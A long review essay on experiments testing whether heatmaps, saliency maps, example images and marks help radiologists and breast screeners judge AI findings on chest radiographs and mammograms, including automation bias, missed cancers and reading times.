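The AI's finding was wrong in 30% of cases. Participants answered whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The same classifier produced all the findings, but the researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, so that a bad experience with one display would not affect the next. They also doubled the pay of the best fifth of participants to keep everyone attentive.

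Three radiologists had rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. An explanation can be good in this sense even if the finding is wrong. A map may highlight a real shadow, for instance, that the AI has called by the wrong name. This gives four combinations:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly rated explanation | Helps readers notice the error | Makes readers doubt a correct finding |
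| Highly rated explanation | Misleads readers into agreeing | Helps readers accept a correct finding |

Written explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Adding a heatmap to the text reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful display. Perhaps readers believe a fluent sentence about a shadow "in the left lower lobe" until they see that the heatmap highlights a different area.

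Readers can therefore use a bad explanation as a warning. How much this helps in practice depends on how often wrong findings come with bad explanations and right findings with good ones. The experiment can't measure this, because Kayser and colleagues picked their 80 cases from 160 so that good and bad explanations would be about equally common. In ordinary use, the proportions depend on the model. If wrong flags usually have plausible maps, as in the data of Chapagai and colleagues, most errors fall in the bottom left cell, where the explanation does harm.

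The evidence on lung nodules is mixed. Kayser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which maps of the nodules' location did not improve performance, but Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment on lung lesions in which performance improved.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar comparison on brain MRI, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further gain from the map was not.

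### Heatmaps before the diagnosis

A hospital could try to prevent blind agreement with the AI by showing its heatmap before its answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) tested this order on bone radiographs with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. (Radiographers take the images, and in the United Kingdom some also write reports on them.) The study used 21 examinations of arms and hands, each with two or more images. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 (57%), and it gave one wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

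Each participant received three examinations. For each image, they decided whether it showed an abnormality, then saw the same image with a Grad-CAM map and decided again. After the last image, they saw the AI's answer for the whole examination, with its confidence, and gave a final decision. The table shows average accuracy.

| Examinations | Before AI | After heatmap | After the AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
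| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap did not help overall, and it significantly lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality. This drop came mostly from the students, whose accuracy on those examinations fell from 63.3% to 50.7%. Students reported changing their minds after seeing a heatmap 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers.

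Heatmaps shown without the AI's finding understandably confuse people. A Grad-CAM map normally has a hottest spot whatever the model's score, so a participant who saw a warm patch on a wrist couldn't tell whether the AI had classified the wrist as broken. The map could only draw attention to a location, which often seems to have been the wrong one.

The gain in the last column is less certain than it looks. The first two columns count decisions about single images, while the last counts decisions about whole examinations. A fracture may be visible in only one of several views, so participants could have improved because they had now seen every view. Nobody received the AI's answer without having seen the heatmaps. Viewing conditions were also bad, since 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone and only 3 used a diagnostic display.

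When the AI was wrong, its answer lowered readers' accuracy, as wrong advice did in the other experiments. Accuracy on those examinations fell by 9.6 points among students and by 4.3 among qualified radiographers between the first decision and the last, even though they had seen a heatmap first.

### Experts who ignored the maps

More experienced readers reacted differently. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) gave 18 bone examinations to each of 12 radiographers with postgraduate training in writing reports. The radiographers again saw the images first, then the Grad-CAM maps, then the AI's answer.

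When these experts saw an abnormality, they compared its location with the map. They agreed completely with 22.2% of the maps, partly with 31.9% and not at all with 45.8%. But the AI's answers matched the experts' majority view on 26 of 30 examinations. A radiographer who rejected every finding with a misplaced map would therefore have rejected many that the experts considered right.

In 216 responses, the experts said the AI had changed their decision only twice and might change it in 35 cases. The maps did affect their trust, which was higher when the map matched their own judgement (a rank correlation of about 0.58). But the earlier tests of single flags found little sign that the location of the colour indicates whether the AI is right, so the experts may have been adjusting their trust based on almost no information.

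The study can't show how well they would catch errors, because it had no independent diagnosis and treated the experts' majority view as the truth. The experts may have been wrong in the four examinations where the AI differed from that view. They also rated the image quality of all four below average.

### Displays that are easier to verify

Some researchers give the reader other images to compare with the patient's instead of showing where the model found its evidence. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a display that puts four other radiographs next to the patient's. If the AI reports a pneumothorax, for example, the reader sees four films on which physicians have confirmed a pneumothorax, and can judge whether the patient's film has the same features.

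The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest radiographs from the NIH collection, viewing three with each of four displays. They chose from 14 diagnoses. The AI was wrong on a third of the radiographs. The saliency maps were those Wang and colleagues had published with the collection.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
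| AI diagnosis with four examples | 69% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis with saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples work best, but each figure in the table has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the three AI displays. When the AI's advice was right, radiologists' accuracy was about 65% with examples, 60% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 50% with a saliency map. The maps may have made experts less likely to follow correct advice, but each of these percentages is based on only about 50 answers.

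The right-hand column shows that wrong advice did not lower accuracy below what physicians achieved alone. Solomon and colleagues interpret this as physicians falling back on their own expertise when the AI is wrong. But the films the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Physicians without AI were right on only 24% of them, so there was little accuracy to lose. Accuracy figures also can't show when a physician who would have given one wrong diagnosis adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis instead. Participants could choose whether to open the saliency map, so some answers in that row may come from people who never saw it.

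The software selects example films by diagnosis alone, so a reader could see the same four films for every patient flagged for pneumothorax, whether the flag is right or wrong. In the odds formula, the examples therefore multiply the odds by 1. They can help only as a textbook would, by improving the reader's own examination of the radiograph. That may be an advantage, because readers are unlikely to mistake another patient's film for proof that the AI had good reasons.

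In the ChestAId experiment, an example image did worse than a box, while here four examples did at least as well as a saliency map. The difference may come from how the marks were made. Radiologists who knew the diagnosis drew the ChestAId boxes, while an early NIH classifier produced the saliency maps.

A counterfactual image shows more directly than a heatmap what the model relied on. A generator alters the patient's radiograph until the AI's answer changes, and the reader compares the two versions. If removing a small round shadow makes the nodule flag disappear, the model depended on that shadow. The reader has good reason to be suspicious of the flag if changing the contrast of the whole film has the same effect. However, a generator can change more than it was supposed to, as the experiments with edited radiographs showed.

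The 2026 review covers an experiment in which 118 people received counterfactual images, LIME maps or maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, another saliency method. Those given counterfactual images scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though higher trust is good only if the AI is reliable. The participants were not medical experts, and the experiment does not show whether a radiologist with a counterfactual image would reject more wrong findings.

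### Ideal boxes and real saliency maps

Several of these experiments compared AI advice with and without a mark. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the mark added in four of them. For the Michigan experiment, "right" means the ordinary model and "wrong" means the biased one.

| Mark | Readers | Advice right | Advice wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrows drawn by a radiologist (Gaube and colleagues) | Non-radiologists | +5.7 | Not tested |
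| | Radiologists | +3.4, not significant | Not tested |
| Sham AI boxes (Bernstein and colleagues) | Radiologists | More cancers followed up | +5.5 on false alarms, not significant |
| Model heatmaps (University of Michigan) | Hospital clinicians | +1.5 | +2, not significant |
| Model saliency maps (Solomon and colleagues) | Physicians, about a third of them radiologists | +1, within error | −2, within error |

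Accurately placed boxes and arrows help people see a finding that is present, and they seem to help most when the reader has less training or the radiograph is hard to read. Because this evidence is for marks that are reliably in the right place, it applies better to a good trained detector than to Grad-CAM, which missed most lung lesions in CheXlocalize.

When an experiment pairs wrong AI advice with a hand-drawn mark, someone has to decide where to draw the box for a finding that doesn't exist, and a radiologist who wants a realistic experiment will choose a believable spot. Right and wrong advice then come with equally plausible boxes, so readers can't tell from the box whether the AI is right. Such experiments therefore can't test whether heatmaps help readers recognize a bad model. They can show whether a mark prompts a closer look at the marked area, and the few results so far suggest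 that it usually doesn't prompt a good enough one.

Only maps from real models can test that idea. These maps added little when the advice was right, which is consistent with their poor localization. When a model was wrong for a reason visible in the map, clinicians without radiology training mostly missed it, although Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that readers sometimes take a bad explanation as a warning. The question is almost untested for radiologists. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, radiologists gave only about 25 answers when the advice was wrong and a saliency map was available.

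## Reader experiments on mammograms

The strongest evidence that heatmaps help radiologists resist wrong advice comes from mammography. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM maps. The radiologists followed wrong recommendations about half as often with the maps as with AI alone. No experiment on chest or bone radiographs found a benefit nearly as large.

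The recommendations resembled BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Category 1 means nothing to report, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign finding that needs follow-up, 4 a finding suspicious enough for a biopsy, and 5 a finding that is very likely cancer. A wrong category can do a lot of harm even without a mark on the image. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which wrong suggestions cut correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

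### Half as many wrong answers

Two of Pesapane's six radiologists had little experience, two had a moderate amount and two had a lot. All six went through the same mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions:

1. without AI
2. with the AI's recommended category
3. with the recommended category and a Grad-CAM map

The researchers moved 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. For half of these, the radiologist saw the AI's category before making a decision, and for the other half, only after reading the mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the counts.

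| What the radiologist did | AI without heatmap | AI with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the wrong advice first and followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Read first, then switched from a right answer to the wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

In the first row, the average radiologist followed about 11 of 30 wrong recommendations without a map and about 5 of 30 with one. The two least experienced radiologists improved the most, from 41.7% to 20.0%, while the two most experienced went from 30.0% to about 17%. Each group had only two people, so one person's habits could account for these differences.

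The maps don't seem to have made radiologists suspicious of all advice, which would have produced a similar table but made the maps of little use. In cases where the researchers had not altered the AI's recommendation, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and maps, so the radiologists still benefited from good advice.

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the table. AuntMinnieEurope also reports an odds ratio, which is the odds of following wrong advice with a map divided by the odds without one. The counts in the first row give 0.38, but the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other influences, gives 0.56. With an odds ratio of 0.56, the rate of following wrong advice would fall from 36.1% to about 24%, which is still a large reduction, by a third.

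### What else could explain the drop

The radiologists saw the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the same 200 mammograms. By then they had spent a session with an AI whose advice the researchers had altered in three cases out of ten, and they may have learned to distrust it. A month's break helps people forget individual images, but it does less to make them forget that the software is unreliable. The sham boxes in Bernstein and colleagues' study had the same problem. A group that read the mammograms a third time without heatmaps would have shown how much of the drop came from practice.

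How the researchers made the errors matters at least as much. When a model makes a real mistake, its heatmap normally matches it, because both come from the same activations. In this experiment, the researchers changed the category after the model had run and probably left the heatmap unchanged.

If the model correctly put a mass in category 4 and the researchers changed this to 3, the radiologist would read "probably benign" next to a map that highlights the mass. The map would then direct the radiologist back to the mass, which contradicts the advice. When real software misses a mass, its map can't do this, because the software found no evidence there to highlight.

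The result therefore supports the claim that when the AI has found the right place but graded it wrongly, a map of that place probably helps a breast radiologist correct the grade. Such errors occur particularly near the boundary between two categories. But the experiment provides little evidence about false findings and missed cancers, where the map is misleading or absent.

Pesapane has since been cautious about the maps too. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises trainees that a saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the AI's output but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Trainees should treat the map as a prompt to look again, never as reassurance.

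### Why the biased-model experiment found less

Heatmaps protected clinicians much less in the University of Michigan's experiment with deliberately biased models. But the Michigan estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as Pesapane's, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

The experiments also required readers to use the map in different ways. In the Michigan experiment, a clinician had to infer from colour on the bones that the model was flawed. Pesapane's radiologists probably had a map that pointed to a real lesion, and they only had to look at the lesion and grade it themselves. That takes no understanding of saliency methods, and a plain arrow might have worked as well.

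The Michigan participants also differed in training, since they were not radiologists. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the least experienced of Pesapane's radiologists gained the most from the maps.

The Michigan researchers randomly assigned people to see maps or not, so practice can't explain their result. Their result is therefore the better guide to what happens when the model is flawed. An experiment that varied the session order and used a model's own mistakes, along with the maps it produced for them, would be better than either study.

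### A map without an answer

Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, showed radiologists the map before the AI's answer. Four radiologists with between 2.5 and 20 years of experience judged 200 masses, all from category 4. Biopsies had shown that 99 were malignant and 101 benign. The researchers cropped each mammogram to a box around the mass, and the experiment then went as follows:

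1. The radiologist decided whether each mass was benign or malignant.
2. Six weeks later, the radiologist decided again, still without AI.
3. Directly afterwards, the radiologist saw an occlusion map and could change the answer.
4. The radiologist then saw the network's prediction and its certainty, and could change the answer again.

| Display | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
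| No AI | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Map alone | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Map, prediction and certainty | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The map alone made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy. Of the changes they based on it, 55% were wrong, compared with 37% of those made with the full display. The full display did help, even though the network was right on only about 73% of the masses, slightly worse than the radiologists.

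One figure in the middle row must be wrong, because a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.7% would give an accuracy of about 76.5%, not 75.3%. If the accuracy is the misprint, the map alone could account for about half of the total gain. But that would be hard to reconcile with the 55% figure, because accuracy falls whenever more than half of the changes are wrong.

These effects are also small, and the radiologists' answers varied even without AI. Each radiologist changed about 21 answers because of the AI. Between their two readings without it, they agreed with themselves only fairly to moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 to 0.60). With two answers that are about equally common, that means they gave a different answer the second time for roughly 20% to 35% of the masses.

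The map had little chance of helping in this experiment. The cropped image already showed the radiologists where the mass was, and they didn't yet know whether the colour was evidence for or against cancer. They were looking for features such as asymmetry and distortion, but the colour lay mostly on the tumour's border, which they found unintuitive at first. Some may also have waited for the prediction before changing anything.

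Even so, three of the four valued the map as quality control for the algorithm. They said they revised their first decision when the network was 70% to 80% certain and the map looked plausible. Chapagai and colleagues' results on chest radiographs give some support for relying on the network's certainty, but almost none for relying on a plausible map.

### Cancers without a mark

Software can also mislead a radiologist by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues measured this in *Automation bias in action* (2026), using Lunit's mammography tool, which draws the scored polygons described earlier. Ten readers from the UK's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

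The researchers chose the mammograms so that the tool would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

| Mammograms | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 cancers the tool missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 cancer-free mammograms with false marks | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers alone, but only five or six with the AI. On the falsely marked mammograms, readers did better with the AI than alone. AuntMinnie reports that six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on the normal mammogram with three false polygons when they read it alone, but only two did with the polygons on the screen.

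A false mark seems inherently easier for a reader to catch than a cancer the software missed. The mark gives the reader a particular place to examine, and an experienced reader may see that nothing is wrong there. When the software marks nothing, the reader can check it only by searching both breasts as if there were no software, and a blank display makes that search seem less necessary.

However, both changes in the table could come from a general reluctance to recall patients in the second round. Readers who recall fewer women will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, whatever the software marks. Such reluctance would also have lowered sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the software did mark, so the results for those cases could be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

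The readers also weren't especially good at dismissing false marks. Their specificity was 39%, so they wrongly recalled about three in five of these patients, although Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that they handled the marks well and kept good specificity. The marks don't seem to have caused the errors, since the readers did worse alone. These mammograms were difficult for both the software and the readers.

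### How much the missed cancers matter

In ordinary screening, the harm depends on how many cancers the software misses. If it marks 90 of 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on the other 10 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in this experiment, readers would miss about three more cancers. To offset that, their sensitivity on the 90 marked cancers would have to rise by just under 4 points. With the mix of cases that Taib and colleagues used, it would have to rise by about 17 points.

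AI support can improve readers' overall sensitivity. In an experiment by Brancato, Magni and Saieva, it raised the mean from 69.2% to 84.5%. But even when the average rises, readers may find fewer of the cancers that the software misses than they would unaided.

According to AuntMinnie, the researchers behind the eye-tracking experiment want vendors to prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They also want vendors to avoid adding marks, since the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These two aims conflict unless the model itself improves, because lowering a model's threshold to catch more cancers also adds false marks.

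### What the eye movements show

Taib and colleagues found that on mammograms with a cancer the AI missed, readers' eyes paused slightly less often with AI (0.44 pauses per second) than without it (0.47). On mammograms with false marks, the pauses were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56). Hall quotes their interpretation that readers put less effort into the search when the tool failed to mark the right area, and reviewed false marks more superficially.

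These changes seem too small to explain the result. The readers paused about 6% less often, but missed nearly half of the cancers that they would have found alone. It is likely that they often looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the software hadn't marked it. If so, telling radiologists to search more carefully would not solve the problem. (The rate of pauses over a whole mammogram can't show whether the eyes landed on the cancer, so this remains a guess.)

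Hall also reports that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling because a reader can't tell whether a blank display means a healthy breast or a missed cancer. The set contained only six healthy mammograms without marks, so the study could easily have failed to detect a similar change in those.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had twelve breast screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them cancer cases, both with and without an AI tool that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The tool raised the average AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither gain was statistically significant.

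| Eye movements | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until the first look at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |

The radiologists did not find the cancer measurably sooner with the AI, since the difference in the first row could be chance, but they spent about a quarter more time on it. This suggests that they used the marks to examine a suspicious area they would have found anyway, which is close to how a check should work. The improved AUROC suggests that the extra second helped.

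They also looked at about a seventh less of the breast, which Gommers and colleagues call a more efficient search. That is true if the software has marked every cancer, but any cancer it missed would be in the area that now gets less attention.

Marks don't always narrow a reader's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot experiment with boxes on chest radiographs, readers found the lesion sooner and looked at it longer, but they also took more time overall and looked at more of the lungs. The effect may depend on the type of image or on how the software displays its marks.

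### Reading first

If marks change where people look, hospitals could show them later. Gommers told AuntMinnie, in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that the timing of the marks will be essential for safe use, and that further experiments are comparing marks that appear at once with marks that appear on request. Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI output, and says that of the available protections this one takes the least effort.

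Pesapane and colleagues' results give little support to this advice. Without maps, radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before reading, and dropped a correct reading for it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. Some of the 36.1% must be coincidence, because a radiologist who differs from a colleague by one category may reach the same wrong answer without the AI. Reading first may still protect the search, since the radiologist has to look over the whole breast before any mark appears.

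### Why residents changed their ratings

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked readers why the AI had changed their minds. Ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience rated 223 breasts and scored their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the same images again, along with their first ratings and the output of BreastView, a product that marks suspicious regions and gives a level of suspicion. Whenever they changed a rating or their confidence, they had to choose a reason.

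| AI output | Readings | Rating raised | Rating lowered | Only confidence changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No findings | 1,460 | 12 | 67 | 200 |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 | 16 | 55 |
| High suspicion | 330 | 63 | 3 | 57 |

For 79 of the 216 changed ratings, the residents said the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and the marks seem to have led them to re-examine the image. For another 70, they said they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. Their reasons for the rest were unclear.

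When the residents changed only their confidence, they gave trust in the AI as the reason in 271 of 325 cases and mentioned an overlooked finding in only 18. Most of these changes followed a result of "no findings", which gave the residents no region to look at again.

With AI, the residents became more confident but not much more accurate. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents did improve on the most important decision. Among breasts that the experts rated 4 or 5, they gave one of those ratings to 82.3% with AI and 72.0% without it.

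Trusting the AI when it reported no findings was especially risky here because the software analysed only ordinary mammograms. The residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices and can reveal a mass that overlapping tissue hides on a flat image. If a resident saw a mass only on the slices and lowered the rating because the AI reported no findings, they would have deferred to software that had not analysed those slices.

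Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reread the images without AI, so some of the changes may have come from the second look. They also measured agreement with experts rather than with biopsy results.

The low-suspicion row contains few cases, but it suggests another way to read the results of Taib and colleagues. Residents lowered five ratings and raised only one after a low-suspicion result, so a weak mark may reassure readers rather than alarm them. The three false polygons in AuntMinnie's example all had low scores, and readers may have dismissed them because of those scores, not because they had examined the tissue. If so, they relied on the AI both when they correctly cleared the normal mammogram and when they missed the unmarked cancers.

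### Something to check when nothing is marked

One possible remedy is to tell the reader how reliable the AI is on a given mammogram. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) describes such a tool, which researchers presented at the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. They reported a sensitivity of 93% and that 94.6% of negative results were correct. A warning that the AI is unreliable on a particular image would give a radiologist a reason to search that image again, even if it had no marks. The two figures don't show whether radiologists would find the missed cancers on a second search.

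In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, recommends instead that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of local cases. She warns that radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine makes the system worse. These tests can measure how often the software misses cancers, which a radiologist can't learn from one unmarked mammogram.

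## What radiologists do and say in hospitals

Radiologists in a hospital have a queue of patients and may skip a check they know how to do, while readers in an experiment usually have time to look at a mark. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how radiologists handle AI results in ordinary work, spending more than 500 hours in a large US teaching hospital over ten months from January 2019. They observed 40 radiologists in three departments on more than 1,000 cases, some of them without AI, and held 33 interviews.

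| | Chest CT | Mammography | Bone age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Find lung nodules | Find signs of breast cancer | Judge how mature a child's skeleton is |
| What the tool displayed | A circle at each suspected nodule | A star for a mass, a triangle for calcifications, a plus sign for both | An age in years and months, with "normal" or "abnormal" |
| What else the radiologist could consult | Slices 1 and 5 mm thick, earlier scans | Flat and three-dimensional images, earlier mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One radiograph of the hand and a textbook |
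| What radiologists did when the AI disagreed | Tested the result and often changed their own | Took a quick look and mostly ignored it | Reread the same film and rarely changed their answer |

None of the tools showed a saliency heatmap or a reason for its result. In each of the three departments, the radiologists formed their own opinion first, and the AI's result conflicted with it in most of the cases observed. On CT and mammograms, this was usually because the AI had marked places they had not.

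### How the chest radiologists tested a circle

Lebovitz and colleagues call what the chest radiologists did interrogation. It went roughly like this:

1. Read the whole scan without AI, first in thick slices and then in thin ones, and note every nodule.
2. Display the circles and return to each unexpected one. Zoom in and scroll through the neighbouring slices. A blood vessel continues from slice to slice, while a nodule appears and then vanishes.
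3. Change the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density.
4. Look for the same spot on earlier scans, because one that has stayed the same size for years is probably harmless.
5. Accept or reject the circle.

One radiologist found three circles on spots he had not noted. He accepted two and rejected the third. Another radiologist rejected two circles because they lay on bits of bone that jut into the chest and can look like nodules.

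These steps test the finding without examining the model. The radiologists wondered why the tool had circled one spot and not another, but they never found out. They could manage without knowing because the scan contained enough information for them to judge the finding themselves, and for that purpose a circle was as useful as a heatmap.

The first step takes no extra time, because a radiologist without AI would take it too. Lebovitz and colleagues did not time the other steps, but the chest radiologists thought they were worth the effort. One called the tool "mission-critical". When it failed to load one afternoon, another radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on a different case while she waited. She reluctantly wrote her report without it.

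### Why the other departments did not

The breast radiologists each read more than 100 patients' images a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Spending 30 seconds per patient checking the marks would have added more than 50 minutes to the day. After years of seeing marks on scars and harmless calcifications, they were also convinced that the time would be wasted, and one said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

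The radiologists who assessed bone age had little they could use to check the AI's estimates. One of them estimated a boy's bone age at 8 or 9, then saw that the AI's estimate was close to 10. She tried to find out why by going through the same film and textbook again, and kept her answer.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things influence whether radiologists interrogate an AI result: whether they expect it to reduce their uncertainty, how pressed for time they are, and how much other evidence they have. This is plausible, but three departments with three different tools are too few to separate the influences. The study does show that marking the image isn't enough to get radiologists to interrogate a result. The mammography tool marked locations and distinguished masses from calcifications, and the radiologists still mostly ignored it.

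However, I would not conclude that the breast radiologists were careless. One of them dismissed a mark at once because, during her own reading, she had already found the same mass on a mammogram from two years before. To an observer, this would look the same as a quick dismissal by a radiologist who had not considered that part of the image at all.

Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that radiologists in these two departments mostly accepted or ignored the AI without reflection. But in nearly all the episodes they describe, radiologists ignored the AI, while the greater worry with a persuasive heatmap is that they would accept its findings blindly.

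The bone-age department was the only one where a heatmap might have answered a question radiologists were asking. They suspected that the tool relied on the wrist bones, which several of them gave less weight, and one asked whether there was any way to tell. Saliency maps were available for the underlying algorithm, but the hospital had not installed them. A map would have helped only if it was accurate enough to distinguish the wrist from the fingers. Lebovitz and colleagues favour such explanations, but expect them to make it easier to interrogate the tool's results without making busy radiologists more willing to do so.

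A chest radiograph is more like the hand film than a CT scan. The radiologist can change the contrast and look at earlier films, but has no slices to scroll through. Interrogation, which succeeded on CT, may therefore not succeed with heatmaps on chest radiographs.

Nobody knows whether interrogation made the diagnoses better, because the researchers had no long-term follow-up of the patients. The two circles that the chest radiologist accepted may have been nodules or false alarms. In the breast department, a radiologist recalled a patient because of a spot that the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. The AI may have been right, and the visit may have been unnecessary. But another radiologist said she would never cancel a biopsy just because the AI had marked nothing, and that attitude protects patients when the software misses a cancer.

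### What a mark costs in seconds

Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, recorded how long 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital took to read 18,680 chest radiographs in their daily work. The radiologists could see the AI's scores and a contour map of its findings for two months, and the hospital hid both for another two.

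| AI result | Mean reading time, AI hidden | Mean reading time, AI visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No finding | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| At least one finding | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

When the software had marked something, seeing the mark did not measurably change the reading time. The confidence interval rules out an average increase of more than about 0.6 seconds. Either the radiologists checked the marks very briefly, or the marks saved them about as much time in searching as they spent checking.

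When radiologists could see the AI's score, their reading times rose more steeply with that score. Shin and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were spending time judging whether the AI was right. But most of the steeper rise could come from the low end of the scale, where films took less time to read than before.

The averages also leave out the films most likely to have involved a long check. The researchers excluded 2,472 films, 12% of the total, because their reading times were outliers, with a cut-off at 51 seconds. Many of these readings were probably interrupted, but a radiologist who followed all the steps above could easily take longer than that.

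Comparing a film with an earlier one seems to take little time. Radiologists took about two seconds longer to read a film when the patient had a comparable earlier one, whether or not the AI was visible. Some of this difference may be because patients with earlier films tend to be sicker.

The clearest change was on films without a mark, where radiologists saved 2.2 seconds, or 17% of their reading time. The timings can't show whether they missed more findings as a result. Part of the saving may also come from easier films, because the hospital did not assign films at random and fewer had findings in the months with AI.

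AI's effect on reading time may differ elsewhere. Shin and colleagues cite a study of a version of the same software in health screening centres, where the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI.

### What doctors want to see

The same hospital had earlier surveyed its doctors about the software, Lunit's INSIGHT CXR. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports complete answers from 13 radiologists and 78 other clinicians. Eleven of the 13 radiologists said the location of the lesion was among the results they mainly consulted. Nine named the total score for the film, and only three named the score for each finding.

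That makes sense if radiologists use the mark to decide where to look, but not if they use it to decide whether to believe the flag. Chapagai and colleagues found that the score separated right flags from wrong ones better than the location of the colour did.

In the survey, 69% of radiologists preferred a greyscale heatmap, while 59% of other clinicians preferred colour. Respondents were not asked why. Radiologists may prefer greyscale because they work from small differences in grey, which a coloured patch can hide.

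The most common request for the future, from 59% of all respondents, was automatic comparison with earlier images. The chest radiologists made this comparison by hand on CT, and a heatmap of a single film can't replace it.

Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 primary care doctors in Singapore for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. The doctors worked at a clinic that used Lunit's heatmaps before a radiologist had reported the film. One doctor pointed out that the software highlights a patch of pneumonia even if it has shrunk since the last film, so the heatmap doesn't help doctors judge whether the patient is recovering.

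The doctors found the heatmap useful for locating a single abnormality but confusing when, as one put it, "the whole heat map lights up". The clinic had lowered the software's threshold from 15% to 10% to avoid missing disease, which made such heatmaps more likely. Over about ten weeks in 2025, the software classed 410 of 587 films (70%) as abnormal. Many doctors felt that it flagged too many abnormalities and preferred to wait for the radiologist. The tool seemed most valuable to doctors who were confident in reading films themselves, who are also best able to check it.

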